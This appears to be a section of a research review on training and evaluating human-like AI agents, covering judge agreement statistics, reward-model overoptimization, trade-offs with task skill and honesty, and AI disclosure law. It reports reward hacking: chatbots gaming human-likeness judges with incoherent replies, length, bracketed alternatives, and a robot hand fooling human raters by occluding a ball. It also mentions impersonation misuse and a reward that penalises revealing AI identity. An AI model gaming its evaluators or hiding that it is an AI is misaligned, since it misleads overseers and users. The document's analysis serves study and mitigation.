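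A game character that players find slightly more convincing than a real person still serves its purpose. But a simulated user for testing a chatbot should change the subject as often as real users do, and a rate of 57% suggests that it might not. Developers can check this without asking judges, by comparing how often people and the agent show behaviours like this.

### What an average hides when judges disagree

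An average of 50% can arise in very different ways:

| What happens | Average win rate | How often two judges agree about a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge is torn about every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Half the pairs fool every judge and the rest fool nobody | 50% | 100% |
| Half the judges always pick the agent and the rest always pick the human | 50% | About 50% |

Only the first agent is hard to recognise in general. Judges recognise the second in half its clips, so its developers should find out what those clips have in common. Each judge is either always right or always wrong about the third, so the judges' individual records distinguish it from the first, although the agreement rate doesn't. Researchers therefore need to publish results by clip and by judge as well as the average.

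Agreement rates also need a baseline. Two people who guess between two options agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If judges agree on 70% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.4. A reported kappa may describe agreement between people other than the judges. Milani and colleagues report an average of 0.84, but this measures how consistently two researchers categorised the judges' written explanations, so it does not show that the judges agreed about which character was human.

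Some researchers combine judgements by majority vote, which makes a small tendency look larger. If five independent judges each have a 60% chance of identifying the human, their majority will be right 68% of the time. Wang and colleagues used the majority of about six people per reply when they compared human accuracy with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The accuracy of a majority is not comparable with that of a single judge.

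Average win rates can also hide how much judges disagree about an agent. In the ranking trial by Guo and colleagues, MAQ+RLPD had a higher average win rate than MAQ+IQL, but judges ranked MAQ+IQL first more often. On the ball-moving task, MAQ+IQL received five first-place votes and MAQ+RLPD received three. On the hammer task, each received four, although MAQ+IQL had never driven in the nail in the researchers' performance tests. These results suggest that judges were more divided about MAQ+IQL, with some ranking it first and others low, while they ranked MAQ+RLPD near the top more consistently.

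## When agents exploit the judge

Reward hacking means raising the reward without gaining the property that developers wanted the reward to measure. The agent doesn't have to intend this. A training algorithm reinforces whatever scores highest, so replies that the judge overrates become more common, as good replies do.

### How training enlarges a small mistake

Imagine a chatbot that gives three kinds of reply. About 80% are stiff, 20% are natural, and one in a thousand contains a trick, such as a string of filler words, that the judge badly overrates. People find the trick no more human than the stiff replies. The judge scores a stiff reply 0, a natural one 1 and the trick 3. The table gives the best policy under the standard objective as β shrinks and the penalty for leaving the starting policy weakens:

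| | Natural replies | Replies with the trick | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 40% | 1.5% | 0.44 |
| β = 1/2 | 55% | 15% | 1.00 |
| β = 1/3 | 31% | 63% | 2.19 |
| β = 1/4 | 6% | 93% | 2.86 |

The average score the judge gives rises with every row, while the share of natural replies nearly triples and then falls sharply. Checking the judge beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem, because a random sample of 100 replies from the untrained chatbot has a 90% chance of containing no trick, and the judge is right about replies without one.

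### How far optimisation can go

Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured this effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained other reward models on its preferences and then optimised policies against those imperfect copies. The gold score rose quickly at first, levelled off and then fell, even as the copy's score continued to climb. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

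R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. If it held that far out, a policy with 7.4 times the KL divergence of the best one would have lost everything it had gained.

The same problem occurs with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted the results of DPO-type training, using GPT-4's choices in place of people's. Correcting for length did not fix the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

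The safe distance also depends on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit comes from treating training as picking the best of N random draws. If the draws come from a normal distribution, the best one lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, of which only about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds ln(2pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, but it can still lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

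Extra data therefore raise the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, an increase of 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The gold model rated general response quality, so the constants may differ for human-likeness. Developers can't calculate a safe β from the formula, but they can expect a judge trained on a few thousand comparisons to support only limited optimisation.

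A KL penalty also offers limited protection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the imperfect reward model's score at a given distance from the starting policy, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. It seems to help mainly by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, which a developer could also do by stopping training sooner.

### Two failures in one chatbot

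*Echo-N1* describes a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect. To make it sound like a person, its developers gave each reply a reward of 1 if a judge thought a human had probably written it and 0 otherwise. They ran into reward hacking with two different judges.

They began by prompting a leading language model to act as the judge. The reward rose throughout training, while the chatbot produced increasingly strange replies that the judge accepted as human. The team collected these replies as a test for other judges, and then trained two judges of its own. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but one sees only the reply and the other also sees the conversation. The table gives the accuracy of each judge:

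| Judge | Ordinary test set | Strange replies from the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that was given only the reply had the highest accuracy on both tests, but when the team used it as a reward, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. For example, "haha no way, same here" sounds human on its own, but not as a reply to someone who has just said that their grandmother died. This judge couldn't detect the mismatch because it wasn't given the other person's message.

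To repair the judge, the team combined three kinds of training example:

- *Replies without context.* People wrote some and language models wrote the others, so the judge could learn differences in style.
- *Replies in context.* The team took conversations between people and replaced the last reply in some of them with one from a language model.
- *Replies in a shuffled context.* The team swapped the final user messages of two conversations and left the replies where they were, so each reply now answered the wrong message.

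A person may have written the mismatched reply in a shuffled example, so its ordinary identity label would still be "human". To learn coherence from the example, the judge has to reject that reply anyway, as a reader would. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (2019) had already used this idea. It gave +1 for the human reply that originally came at that point in a conversation and −1 for a human reply picked at random from elsewhere. An eight-turn conversation could therefore score from 8, if every reply was the original, to −8, if every reply was random.

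According to *Echo-N1*, only one of the two judges, the one that saw the conversation, could be used for reinforcement learning. It balanced natural wording with coherence, and the reward rose steadily during training. But it rejected only 31.3% of the strange replies from the first failure, so most of them would still have earned a reward. With longer training, the agent might have started producing them again.

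The results after the repair look good but come almost entirely from language-model evaluators. On a public benchmark, the chatbot's human-likeness score was 2.85 before training, 3.08 after imitation and 3.12 after reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons of emotional conversation, an automatic evaluator preferred the final chatbot to the original model 79.9% of the time and to the imitation-trained version 65.9% of the time. These two figures are hard to reconcile because the same evaluator preferred the original model to the imitation-trained one. In a separate test of empathy, the final chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the original model succeeded in none.

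Most of these gains are in empathy, for which the team used a second reward model, so they are weak evidence about the human-likeness judge. The small rise from 3.08 to 3.12 is more relevant. *Echo-N1* reports no blind test with people, so it is unclear whether the repaired judge made the chatbot seem more human to its users.

The empathy reward is another judge that did well on a test set and badly in training. A reward model that gave each reply a numerical score picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for a model that reasoned before choosing. When the team trained the chatbot on the numerical scores, its replies soon grew to the maximum length. The better replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer, and the model had learned to favour length itself. Scoring each reply against a good reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training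 samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a yes or no also delayed it, but neither change eliminated it.

### Why patching each trick is not enough

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the judge's scores rose throughout training, yet the judge-trained models never won a comparison with a real human reply. Scores reached about 1.4 out of 2 for the model that answered directly and 1.8 for the one that reasoned first. The average log-probability of the real human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 for the direct model and −10.2 for the reasoning model, so the model with the higher score had moved much further from what people say.

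Models found several ways to satisfy the judge, which looked for the meaning and information of the real reply:

- writing very long replies
- repeating details from the conversation
- asking needless questions to clarify something
- putting alternative replies in brackets
- copying recent messages word for word

A reply that includes several possible answers is more likely to contain the real one, which explains why the brackets worked. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward for suitable length, but the models found other tricks.

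All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so a better judge leaves agents fewer mistakes to exploit. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because the three commercial models in the Echo-N1 test, which came from different companies, all accepted most of the strange replies.

The length penalty in Turing-RL has a similar limitation. A reply twice as long as the real user's loses about 0.09 in chat and 0.12 on Reddit, but below the cap, one extra point on the judge's seven-point scale adds 0.17. If the judge gave these longer replies one more point, the policy would still gain from writing them.

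### Replies that seem too human

Wang and colleagues capped Turing-RL's reward because they saw a warning sign in the judge scoring a generated reply as much more human than the real one. A reply can't be more human than a human reply, so a very high score suggests that the policy has learned to produce something the judge overvalues. They saw this kind of reward hacking in preliminary experiments.

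Capping the reward at 5 still leaves an incentive to use tricks, because a trick that scores 7 gets more reward than a reply that the judge can't tell from the user's, which scores 4. Lowering the cap to 4 would give both the same reward. Developers could also reduce the reward for scores above 4, so that the policy gets the most reward when it is indistinguishable from the user, but this would penalize good replies that the judge scored too high.

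Despite the cap, people chose the final model's chat replies more often than the real ones, with a 57% win rate. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit systematic blind spots in the judge. They used a different language model for automatic evaluation and then tested the policy with human judges, whose choices confirmed the improvement over imitation. This rules out the worst outcome, in which the policy improves only by the training judge's standards, but people may share some of the judge's biases, such as a preference for replies that stay on the subject.

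### What HAL's trait scores reveal

Since HAL's score is a weighted sum of sixteen named traits, Hasan and colleagues could check which traits changed. They compared simulated patients from Qwen2.5-14B before and after training. The largest change was in brief, casual replies, the trait with by far the largest weight.

The patients also became more alike. After training, their ratings varied less for brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic, and direct answers about themselves, but more for references to recent activity and slang. Hasan and colleagues do not consider these observations conclusive, and a narrower range may only mean that a model stopped making an occasional mistake. But real patients differ in how much they talk, and medical trainees who practise only on patients who give short answers won't learn how to interrupt one who rambles.

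The blind test could not have detected this loss of variety, because each participant compared only two patients at a time. It also cannot show that the model learned anything beyond writing shorter replies. Many participants said they took short replies as a sign of a human, so a model that had learned only to write less might also have won more comparisons.

Hasan and colleagues describe readable traits as a practical safeguard against reward hacking, and these traits do make some problems easy to find and correct. A developer who sees that brevity dominates the score could reduce its weight, or stop rewarding further brevity once replies are as short as those of real patients. The 73 conversations with actors that the researchers used to check their score could provide a target for both the average and the spread of reply lengths.

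But the safeguard covers only what the sixteen traits describe. If a patient contradicted an earlier symptom, none of the traits would clearly capture it. And because GPT-5 gives the ratings, a trick that made it misjudge a trait would look like a real improvement.

### When people are fooled

Agents can also exploit human judges. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and people watching the video rewarded this behavior. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

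A second camera would have exposed the judges' mistake, as would measuring whether the fingers touched the ball. Adding more judges or running a blind test with the same camera would not have exposed it, because everyone would still have seen the ball from the same angle.

Appearance is part of the goal in human-likeness, so it can be harder to say what counts as an illusion. A background character who looks natural from only one angle is good enough for a film that shows only that angle, but not for a game where players can walk around the character. Judges therefore need at least the same views and information as the eventual audience. In conversation, people who see a reply without the messages before it would be as easy to fool as Echo-N1's first trained judge.

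### Keeping the judge up to date

Devlin and colleagues' objection to using their navigation classifiers as a reward applies to classifiers that stay fixed while the agent learns. Two of their six designs are equivalent to the discriminators in adversarial imitation learning. Those discriminators do serve as rewards, but they keep training on the agent's latest behaviour. If an agent discovers that walking in small circles earns a high score, the discriminator's next update can include those circles as examples of machine behaviour.

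Updating the classifier would answer only half of the objection if it still learned from identity labels. It would learn to detect any remaining difference between the agent and humans, including details that no viewer notices, such as a fixed turning angle. To track perceived human-likeness, developers would also need new perception labels. After each stage of training, people would compare pairs of the agent's recent recordings, and the developers would add these comparisons to the data before training resumed.

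The time required would be manageable for the navigation task. Devlin and colleagues found that people reached the target in 26 seconds on average, so watching two clips of that length takes just under a minute. Ten rounds of 200 comparisons would take about 29 hours, while watching all the agent's practice would take about 1,300. Nobody has tested on this task whether 200 new comparisons per round are enough to correct the judge.

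Fresh labels are most useful for behaviour that the judge now scores highly, because its mistakes there do the most damage. In the invented chatbot at the start of this section, the trick appears in almost no replies before training but in 15% of them at β = 1/2. A sample of 20 replies taken then has a 96% chance of including at least one that uses the trick.

Periodic blind tests can also show when training should stop. At each checkpoint, new human judges can compare the current agent with an earlier one. If the automatic score has risen but people no longer prefer the newer agent, further training is probably teaching it to exploit the automatic judge. Small differences take many judgements to detect, so the tests have to be far enough apart for the agent to change noticeably. Developers can reduce the number of judgements needed by keeping several old checkpoints and comparing the newest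 with a much earlier one. However, that comparison can miss a recent decline, because an agent may still beat its early version long after its performance has peaked.

The judges should also see several samples from each agent side by side. Five simulated patients who all answer in four words look suspicious together, even if each would pass for a person on its own.

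## Human-likeness compared with usefulness, skill and honesty

Developers rarely want an agent only to be human-like. People also have to find it useful, it has to do its task, and it should not mislead anyone about what it is. Training toward human-likeness can help or harm each of these goals.

### Whether users prefer a human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested whether people like assistants to sound human. Their score, HumT, uses the early language model GPT-2 to compare two probabilities:

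HumT(s) = ln [P("He said" or "She said", then s) / P("It said", then s)]

where s is the first 300 characters of a text. If the text is twice as probable with a person as the speaker, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. Four students who knew the project also sorted texts by hand, and those they called human-like had higher scores on average.

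HumT measures whether a text sounds like a particular person talking. A dry technical manual would score low even if a person wrote it, so a low score does not mean that judges would think a machine wrote the text.

Across five datasets of preferred and rejected answers, the preferred answers had lower average human-likeness scores. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations with many questions about values, where preferred answers scored 0.04 lower, or about 4% less human-like. For greetings, preferred answers were about 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

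These comparisons don't isolate tone, because the two answers often came from different language models. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. One model replies only that it can help, while the other lists ways to do it. Most people would choose the second answer whatever its tone.

Cheng and colleagues then used a method called DumT to make a model's tone less human-like. They selected 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one and used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on them, which lowered its HumT scores. For 500 prompts where the tone had clearly changed, annotators preferred the new answer in 40% of cases and the original in 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some found the new answers "more to the point", and one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry. Others preferred the original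 because it was friendly.

The experiment therefore does not clearly show that users prefer either tone. DumT raised the model's overall score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model rates good answers above bad ones, but part of that gain may come from a flaw in the test. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could score higher by favoring answers without "I", even if it got no better at mathematics. The score fell on the part of the benchmark that covers ordinary chat.

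### Why assistants sound unlike people

As a control, Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on 500 preference pairs chosen at random, without regard to tone. Its HumT score also fell, so training on ordinary preferences was enough to make its answers less human-like.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on behaviour. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had been post-trained, meaning trained further to become assistants. They measured how much probability each model gave to the human responses in Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments.

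Post-training made models match people less closely in all three model families tested. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. The effects are small, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The loss is also growing. Among instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models generally matched people better.

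More training does not have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in earlier experiments, matched people better on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The objective matters more than the amount of training. Giving the model details about a participant, including age, nationality and education, barely changed how well it predicted that person's responses.

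The change also shows in writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same openings from human-written essays, stories and articles, and kept only continuations about as long as the human one. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' text as machine-written, but only 9.2% of the base models' text. The task favours base models because they were trained to continue text, and a detector may use signs that readers miss. Still, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

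Assistant habits cause practical problems when a language model has to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent handles requests, such as changing a flight, from a customer normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models.

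The simulated customers were too cooperative and tended to give all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to push back. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to real users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Agents also succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones, so a company that tested its service this way could overestimate how well it would work.

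The four models specially trained to simulate users or sound human scored between 47 and 67, below most of the general-purpose models. Human-likeness learned in one setting, such as online discussion, may not carry over to a customer-service call.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tried to counter the assistant habits by changing the model's internal activations. They had the model reflect on the same conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding this average difference while the model wrote pushed it toward the user's role. At the most effective settings, its requests became shorter and more casual, and their average rating for user-like style rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5.

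Behaviour was harder to correct than style. Jeong and colleagues took 735 real conversations and had the model predict, turn by turn, when the user would give up. The strongest push raised the share of conversations in which the model predicted an early exit from 48% to 67%, but the model named the correct turn in only 4.4%, the same as without the push. In simulated mathematics tutoring, pushing the model also exaggerated the behaviours it had been told to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students. This made the model more like a stereotype of a user and risked losing the differences between individuals.

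These errors can affect assistants, because developers also train them with simulated users. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), developers consistently use role-playing language models for this. An assistant trained only with patient, well-organised simulated users may be poorly prepared for real ones.

### When human-like behaviour costs performance

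Limiting an agent to human-like movement can make a strong agent worse and a weak one better. MAQ, which limits a robot hand to human movements, made RLPD less successful at its tasks but IQL more successful. RLPD had found effective methods that people don't use, and MAQ ruled out many of them. IQL had found few effective methods, so it benefited from having a set of human movements to use. Human-likeness need not reduce performance, though. The navigation agent that judges could not tell from a person reached its goal about as quickly as the earlier navigation agents.

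In the zone-control game studied by Hösch and colleagues, the team that players most often called human-like used a language model to choose its skills. It won 46.4% of 1,000 games against the team with hand-written rules and lost 51.5%. Hösch and colleagues describe the two teams as statistically equivalent because the difference was not significant (p = 0.103). But the 95% interval for the rule-based team's lead runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the more human-like team could be noticeably weaker.

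Its shooting was certainly less precise, hitting with 32% of shots against 96% for the rule-based team. Neither near-perfect aim nor winning fights brought a large advantage, because the game rewards holding a zone. The team with a single trained policy killed about two opponents for every death but still lost most of its games against both of the other teams. Designers can probably let opponents miss like people do without making the game too easy, as long as the opponents defend the zone well.

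The evidence for chatbots covers fewer abilities. Hasan and colleagues tested emotional intelligence before and after HAL training and found no systematic decline. On one benchmark, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 40.8 to 49.0, while that of the 14-billion-parameter model used in the blind test fell from 54.7 to 52.3. They did not test factual accuracy or reasoning, an omission that hardly matters for a simulated patient but would matter for an assistant that gives medical advice.

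When human-likeness and task success conflict, averaging them into one score can hide poor performance on one of them. An agent that looks perfectly natural but fails half the time could get the same average as one that is adequate at both. It is safer to set a minimum success rate first and then choose the most human-like agent that meets it.

### Whether errors and slowness belong to the target

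Binz and colleagues count people's errors and variability as part of the behaviour that a model should reproduce. This makes sense for a simulated student, patient or customer, because its users need to see what real people get wrong. There is little reason to reproduce errors in an assistant, whose users want it to avoid human mistakes such as a tired accountant forgetting a number.

Random errors are a poor substitute for human ones. Many pupils who add 1/2 and 1/3 answer 2/5, because they add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. A trainee teacher who sees this answer can learn to recognise the misunderstanding behind it. If a simulated pupil gives a random wrong answer, such as 7/9, there is no misunderstanding for the teacher to diagnose.

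Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answers matched people's less often after post-training than before. If post-training had only made the models too consistent, those answers should have matched as often as before. This is evidence that adding randomness alone would not make the models as human-like as they were.

HAL's score rewards typos and signs of impatience, which may help a simulated patient seem real. But a trainee doctor also needs to practise with patients who leave out a medicine or misremember when a symptom started. Developers would have to measure how often real patients do this in consultations and check that simulated patients do it about as often.

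Whether an agent should be slow also depends on its purpose. A robot that moves at a human pace may be easier for people nearby to anticipate, but it doesn't need to fumble its tools. A game character should not react faster than any player could. If developers want an agent to work at a human pace, they should also give it as much time as a person would need for the task. Otherwise they will count successful imitation as failure, as happened when the simulator stopped MAQ's robot hand before a person would have finished hammering.

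### Training a model to say it feels

Developers usually train assistants not to claim feelings. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) reversed that training in five small language models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters). They wrote 100 questions, such as whether the model fears death or wants to continue existing, and trained the models on 90 of them with GRPO. The original version of each model scored the answers, giving higher rewards for stronger expressions of feeling, intention and self-awareness.

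Further training of any kind tended to make these small models worse at other tasks. To separate that effect from the effect of learning to express feelings, Ishikawa and colleagues trained a second version of each model with the reward reversed, so that it learned to deny having an inner life. They repeated both kinds of training five times per model. The table gives the range, across the five models, of the average difference between the two versions in percentage points. A positive number means the version trained to express feelings had the higher value.

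| Test | Difference |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions | −1.9 to −0.5 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes when the text does not give the answer | −3.6 to −0.4 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes when the text gives the answer | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| Correct answers in a test of agreeing with the user | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Changing an answer when the user doubts it | −0.4 to +2.9 |

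All five models trained to claim feelings were slightly less truthful than their reversed versions, which were trained to deny them. This comparison doesn't show whether learning to claim feelings made the models less truthful or learning to deny them made the reversed versions more careful.

Ishikawa and colleagues interpret the fourth row as greater resistance to users' mistaken opinions. A simpler explanation is that the models trained to express feelings gained points by hedging less, since they gave explicit answers more often and a program counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact expected wording. The measure also includes questions on which the user offered no opinion or supported the right answer. In the last row, two of the five models became more likely to abandon an answer under pressure, which does not suggest a general increase in independence.

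The trained models still said they were AI when asked directly. One of them also said it felt anxious about ceasing to exist. A model can therefore be honest about being a machine and still make claims about itself that nobody can verify. Ishikawa and colleagues take no position on whether such feelings could be real, and did not test whether people found the models more human-like.

### The case for convincing imitation and the case against

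Some uses depend on a convincing imitation. Binz and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists could practice difficult cases on simulated patients, where a mistake would not hurt a real one. A company that tests its assistant on simulated customers who become annoyed and leave can find problems that agreeable ones would not reveal. In the zone-control game, players gave the most human-like team the highest average rating for enjoyment. None of these uses requires deception, since a trainee, for example, can know that a patient is simulated and still learn from the conversation.

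The same abilities are useful to someone who does want to deceive. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to write like a particular person is well suited to impersonation, and that criminals could use it for large-scale fraud. Hasan and colleagues name deception and manipulation as risks and acknowledge that they have no direct way to prevent deliberate misuse. Anyone can download their best model, so they can't control who uses it.

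People can also trust an agent too much while knowing that it is a machine. Cheng and colleagues found that a human-like tone in language models' answers correlates strongly (0.87) with language that suggests a friend or partner. They cite earlier research linking such closeness to overreliance and emotional dependence. This makes harm plausible, but their study does not show how often it occurs because it measured the language and not its effects on users.

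### Disclosure and its limits

The most common reply is that people should be told what they are talking to. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems used against crime.

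China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft required providers to make clear to users that they were interacting with an AI. The draft addressed dependence as well as deception, since it also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The character doesn't have to give either notice. A training program can tell a medical student at the start that the patient is simulated, and the patient can then stay in character. In a blind test, researchers can tell participants that some of their partners are machines without saying which.

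Disclosure laws do little against fraudsters, who will ignore them, so Wang and colleagues also recommend watermarks (hidden marks in generated text) and better detectors. Detection may get harder as imitation improves. In the study by Anand and colleagues, the detector Pangram missed about nine in ten of the continuations written by base models. Restricting access to a model can help, but only if its developers have not already released it.

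Developers can also separate a human-like manner from claims to be human. An assistant can use short sentences and casual wording without claiming to be human, but if it says it is spending the afternoon with its sisters, that claim is false outside an agreed fiction. Some current training rewards ignore this difference. AnthroDial, for example, gives a chat no points if the agent reveals that it is an AI. Its developers could keep the rest of the checklist and reverse that rule for users who sincerely ask whether they are talking to an AI.
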